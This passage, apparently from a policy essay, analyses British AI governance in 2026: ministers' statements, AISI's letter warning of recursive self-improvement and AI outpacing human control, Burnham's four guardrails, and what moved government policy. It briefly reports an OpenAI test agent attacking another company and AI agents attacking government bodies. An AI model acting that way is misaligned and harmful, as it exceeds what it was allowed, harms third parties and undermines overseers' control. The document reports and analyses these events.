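The first two resemble what CLTR had proposed a year earlier, but CLTR wanted legal powers over AI developers. Narayan was talking mainly about the essential services the bill already covered, and he did not revive Alex Sobel's shutdown power.

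In the Cabinet Office press release, Narayan also told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted a regulator to have the power to order this, but the minister lacked that power and could only advise it.

### Has the UK banned superintelligence?

At Labour's party conference, shortly before the Imperial speech, Narayan had explained why he was not offering a law. Breese reports that he claimed the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

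John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer needs permission to train a model on copyrighted work, and getting it for so much text is difficult and expensive. But a developer who trains without permission mainly risks being sued by the copyright owners, and is unlikely to be committing a crime. A company can also avoid the problem by training on material it owns or has licensed.

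Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI as the closest test in the British courts. Getty had sued Stability for copying its pictures to train an image generator, but dropped that part of the case because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Companies can train models abroad, where most frontier models come from.

Narayan's first reason is even weaker. A shortage of data centres hinders AI development but does not prohibit it, and the government was trying to end the shortage by creating AI Growth Zones. Even a real ban on development in Britain would not stop people there from using, or being harmed by, a system built in California. Narayan made a similar point at Imperial when he said that the spread of openly available models made it impossible to be "an isolated island".

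At Imperial he said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". This sounded more open than his remark at the conference, but another minister had told the Lords almost the same thing in February. The government had not changed its position on legislation, despite the change in its tone between the winter and the autumn.

### The letter from AISI's directors

On 29 November AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They said they did not know how far it would go, but that it might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

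They found "significant limitations" in existing safety methods and no reliable evidence that these would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that there were "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but stressed that they remained "highly uncertain".

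Some of their evidence came from AISI's own tests. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. These figures support the claim that AI is advancing quickly, at least at hacking, but they are weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement.

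For that, AISI relied partly on companies' accounts of their own work. Anthropic, for example, had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development. AISI's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, notes that people still set research priorities and judge results, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The main concern is that if AI shortens the interval between generations of models, testers will have less time to measure what each can do and develop safeguards before a more capable one arrives.

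Outsiders struggle to check what the companies report. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with coding. But Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors.

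### The Manchester Compact

Burnham read from the letter on 30 November at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. He said it was time to draw "a line in the sand": humans had to stay in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wanted other countries to agree four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
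- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hoped to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. Before the group's next meeting, in Miami, AISI would publish proposals for international standards. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

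Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee, asked the prime minister about the redacted evidence and whether the companies would accept the principles. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister did not comment on the redactions, but said some people in the companies had told him that intervention was needed. That is somewhat encouraging, but Anthropic had just shown that a company can support outside scrutiny and still decide how much of the result others can read. The second and third guardrails would address this only if somebody could enforce them.

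Burnham did not promise a domestic law to do that. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that countries should first agree on common principles, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not fully deal with the problem. Downing Street promised one amendment that day, which would commit ministers to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services but would put no duty on AI developers. This was less than Narayan's October statement had led people to expect.

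One argument for seeking an agreement first is that most frontier developers are abroad, and a company may resist a rule that applies only in Britain but accept one that also binds its competitors. But an agreement could take a long time, and if the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about fivefold between Burnham's appearance and the summit. Burnham conceded that governments might have to start before then. Britain does not need other countries' permission to require incident reports from companies that sell AI to the British public, and having a law already in force might strengthen its position in negotiations.

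Business Quarter also reports that the government replied to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 20 November, again pointing to existing regulators. The campaigners complained on 1 December that no reply had appeared, but they seem to have missed it.

By early December the government had still given no timetable for a bill, and the international plan faced obstacles. These included American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and disagreements within the British government, according to Politico reporting that the Greek news site Enikos summarised on 4 December.

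### What safety organisations said

The access dispute was one of the best examples available to people who wanted binding regulation, but they seem to have made little public use of it. There is no known statement about the White House's request from ControlAI, PauseAI UK, CLTR, GovAI or the Ada Lovelace Institute, though any of them may have commented.

The closest thing to a response came from Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, who told The Guardian in October that the leading companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models and that superintelligent AI might emerge within 12 months. In Butcher's account, Irving did not discuss AISI's access.

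Campaigners elsewhere had moved on to recursive self-improvement. On 28 September, Brakel (2026) called in *We must pressure AI companies* for immediate limits on companies' use of it. Brakel, policy director of the American Future of Life Institute, was responding to a joint statement by heads of state about controlling frontier models.

ControlAI could fairly welcome a prime minister who talked about losing control of AI, but Burnham had not accepted the ban proposed in the group's *Superintelligent AI*. His guardrails would allow companies to continue as long as people stayed in control and experts could check the work.

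### What moved the government?

In February 2026 Narayan praised governments for talking less about abstract, long-term risks. By October he was speaking of "the age of super intelligence", and in November Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point". The order of events rules out some explanations for this change.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Burnham becomes prime minister; OpenAI discloses that an agent it was testing attacked another company |
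| 8–11 September | Sobel introduces his bill to ban superintelligence; more than 70 MPs and peers ask Burnham to support it and to seek a treaty through the G20 |
| 22 September | Burnham's plan for a G20 agreement on AI becomes public |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request |
| 11–12 October | Access returns; Narayan announces his measures |
| Late November | A cyberattack forces the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline |
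| 28–29 November | Burnham speaks to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind; AISI's directors write to him |
| 30 November | Burnham proposes the four guardrails |

The change of prime minister explains the new arrangements better than it explains the warnings. Only a prime minister can give the AI minister a place at cabinet or decide to chair a committee on AI. But Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how much more prominent AI had become since he took office, which suggests that he was reacting to events as well as bringing in a new policy.

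The October measures closely matched the reported AI incidents. Breese describes reports of AI agents from American companies attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and Narayan responded with plans for incidents involving agents. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came too late to influence Narayan, though it probably made Burnham's warning more urgent. Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may have occurred because victims had become better at recognising AI's involvement, and investigators were still examining the attack on the department.

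Warnings from inside the companies also had an effect. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned, accusing AI companies of failing to act responsibly, and in September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "pace the frontier". Narayan mentioned the predictions of companies and their employees in his speech, and Burnham said he had intervened partly because of conversations with the companies' leaders. These people had an interest in what they predicted, though someone who resigns in protest has less to gain from exaggerating. Salvaggio calls the idea of an "intelligence explosion" one of the promises of the AI boom, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

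Despite its new name and narrower remit, AISI told Burnham that he might lose control of AI. Its letter was his most authoritative evidence, but it cannot have started the change, because he had chosen AI as a priority for the G20 two months earlier. The letter arrived the day before he used it in Parliament, and he said he had taken considerable advice before speaking, so officials may well have prepared it to support an announcement he had already decided to make. AISI more likely influenced him through its earlier briefings and test results.

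Burnham told MPs that his intervention had come from AISI, the companies and conversations with other leaders, and he did not mention a campaign group. Politicians do not always credit people who lobby them, so this is only modest evidence that advocates did not influence him.

The G20 plan is the best evidence in their favour. It became public 11 days after the letter from MPs and peers. But Britain was due to hold the presidency anyway, and any prime minister who wanted an international agreement on AI would have thought of using it. Downing Street may also have been working on the plan before the letter arrived. Narayan's refusal to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" shows that he had noticed the demand for legislation, but not that it had persuaded him.

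CLTR has a similar claim to credit for the October measures, because its recommendations came first and some of the details match. But officials would have got the same idea from the reports of attacks by AI agents, and the American task force had announced its own rule on incident reporting three days before Narayan spoke.

The government adopted incident reporting, independent checks and international talks. AISI or the companies also favoured versions of these ideas, and recent events had made them look sensible, so it is unclear from the timing how much advocates contributed. The government did not adopt proposals from campaigners and parliamentary committees that ministers and most companies did not want, such as a ban on superintelligence or a dedicated AI law. This suggests that advocacy was not the main cause of the government's new tone, though two years of briefings may have made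 politicians more willing to believe AISI's warning.

Better evidence may appear later. Early drafts of the G20 plan would show whether it existed before 11 September, and officials' notes might show whose proposals they consulted when they wrote the October measures. If those papers cite CLTR or ControlAI, the advocates will have a much stronger claim than the dates alone give them.
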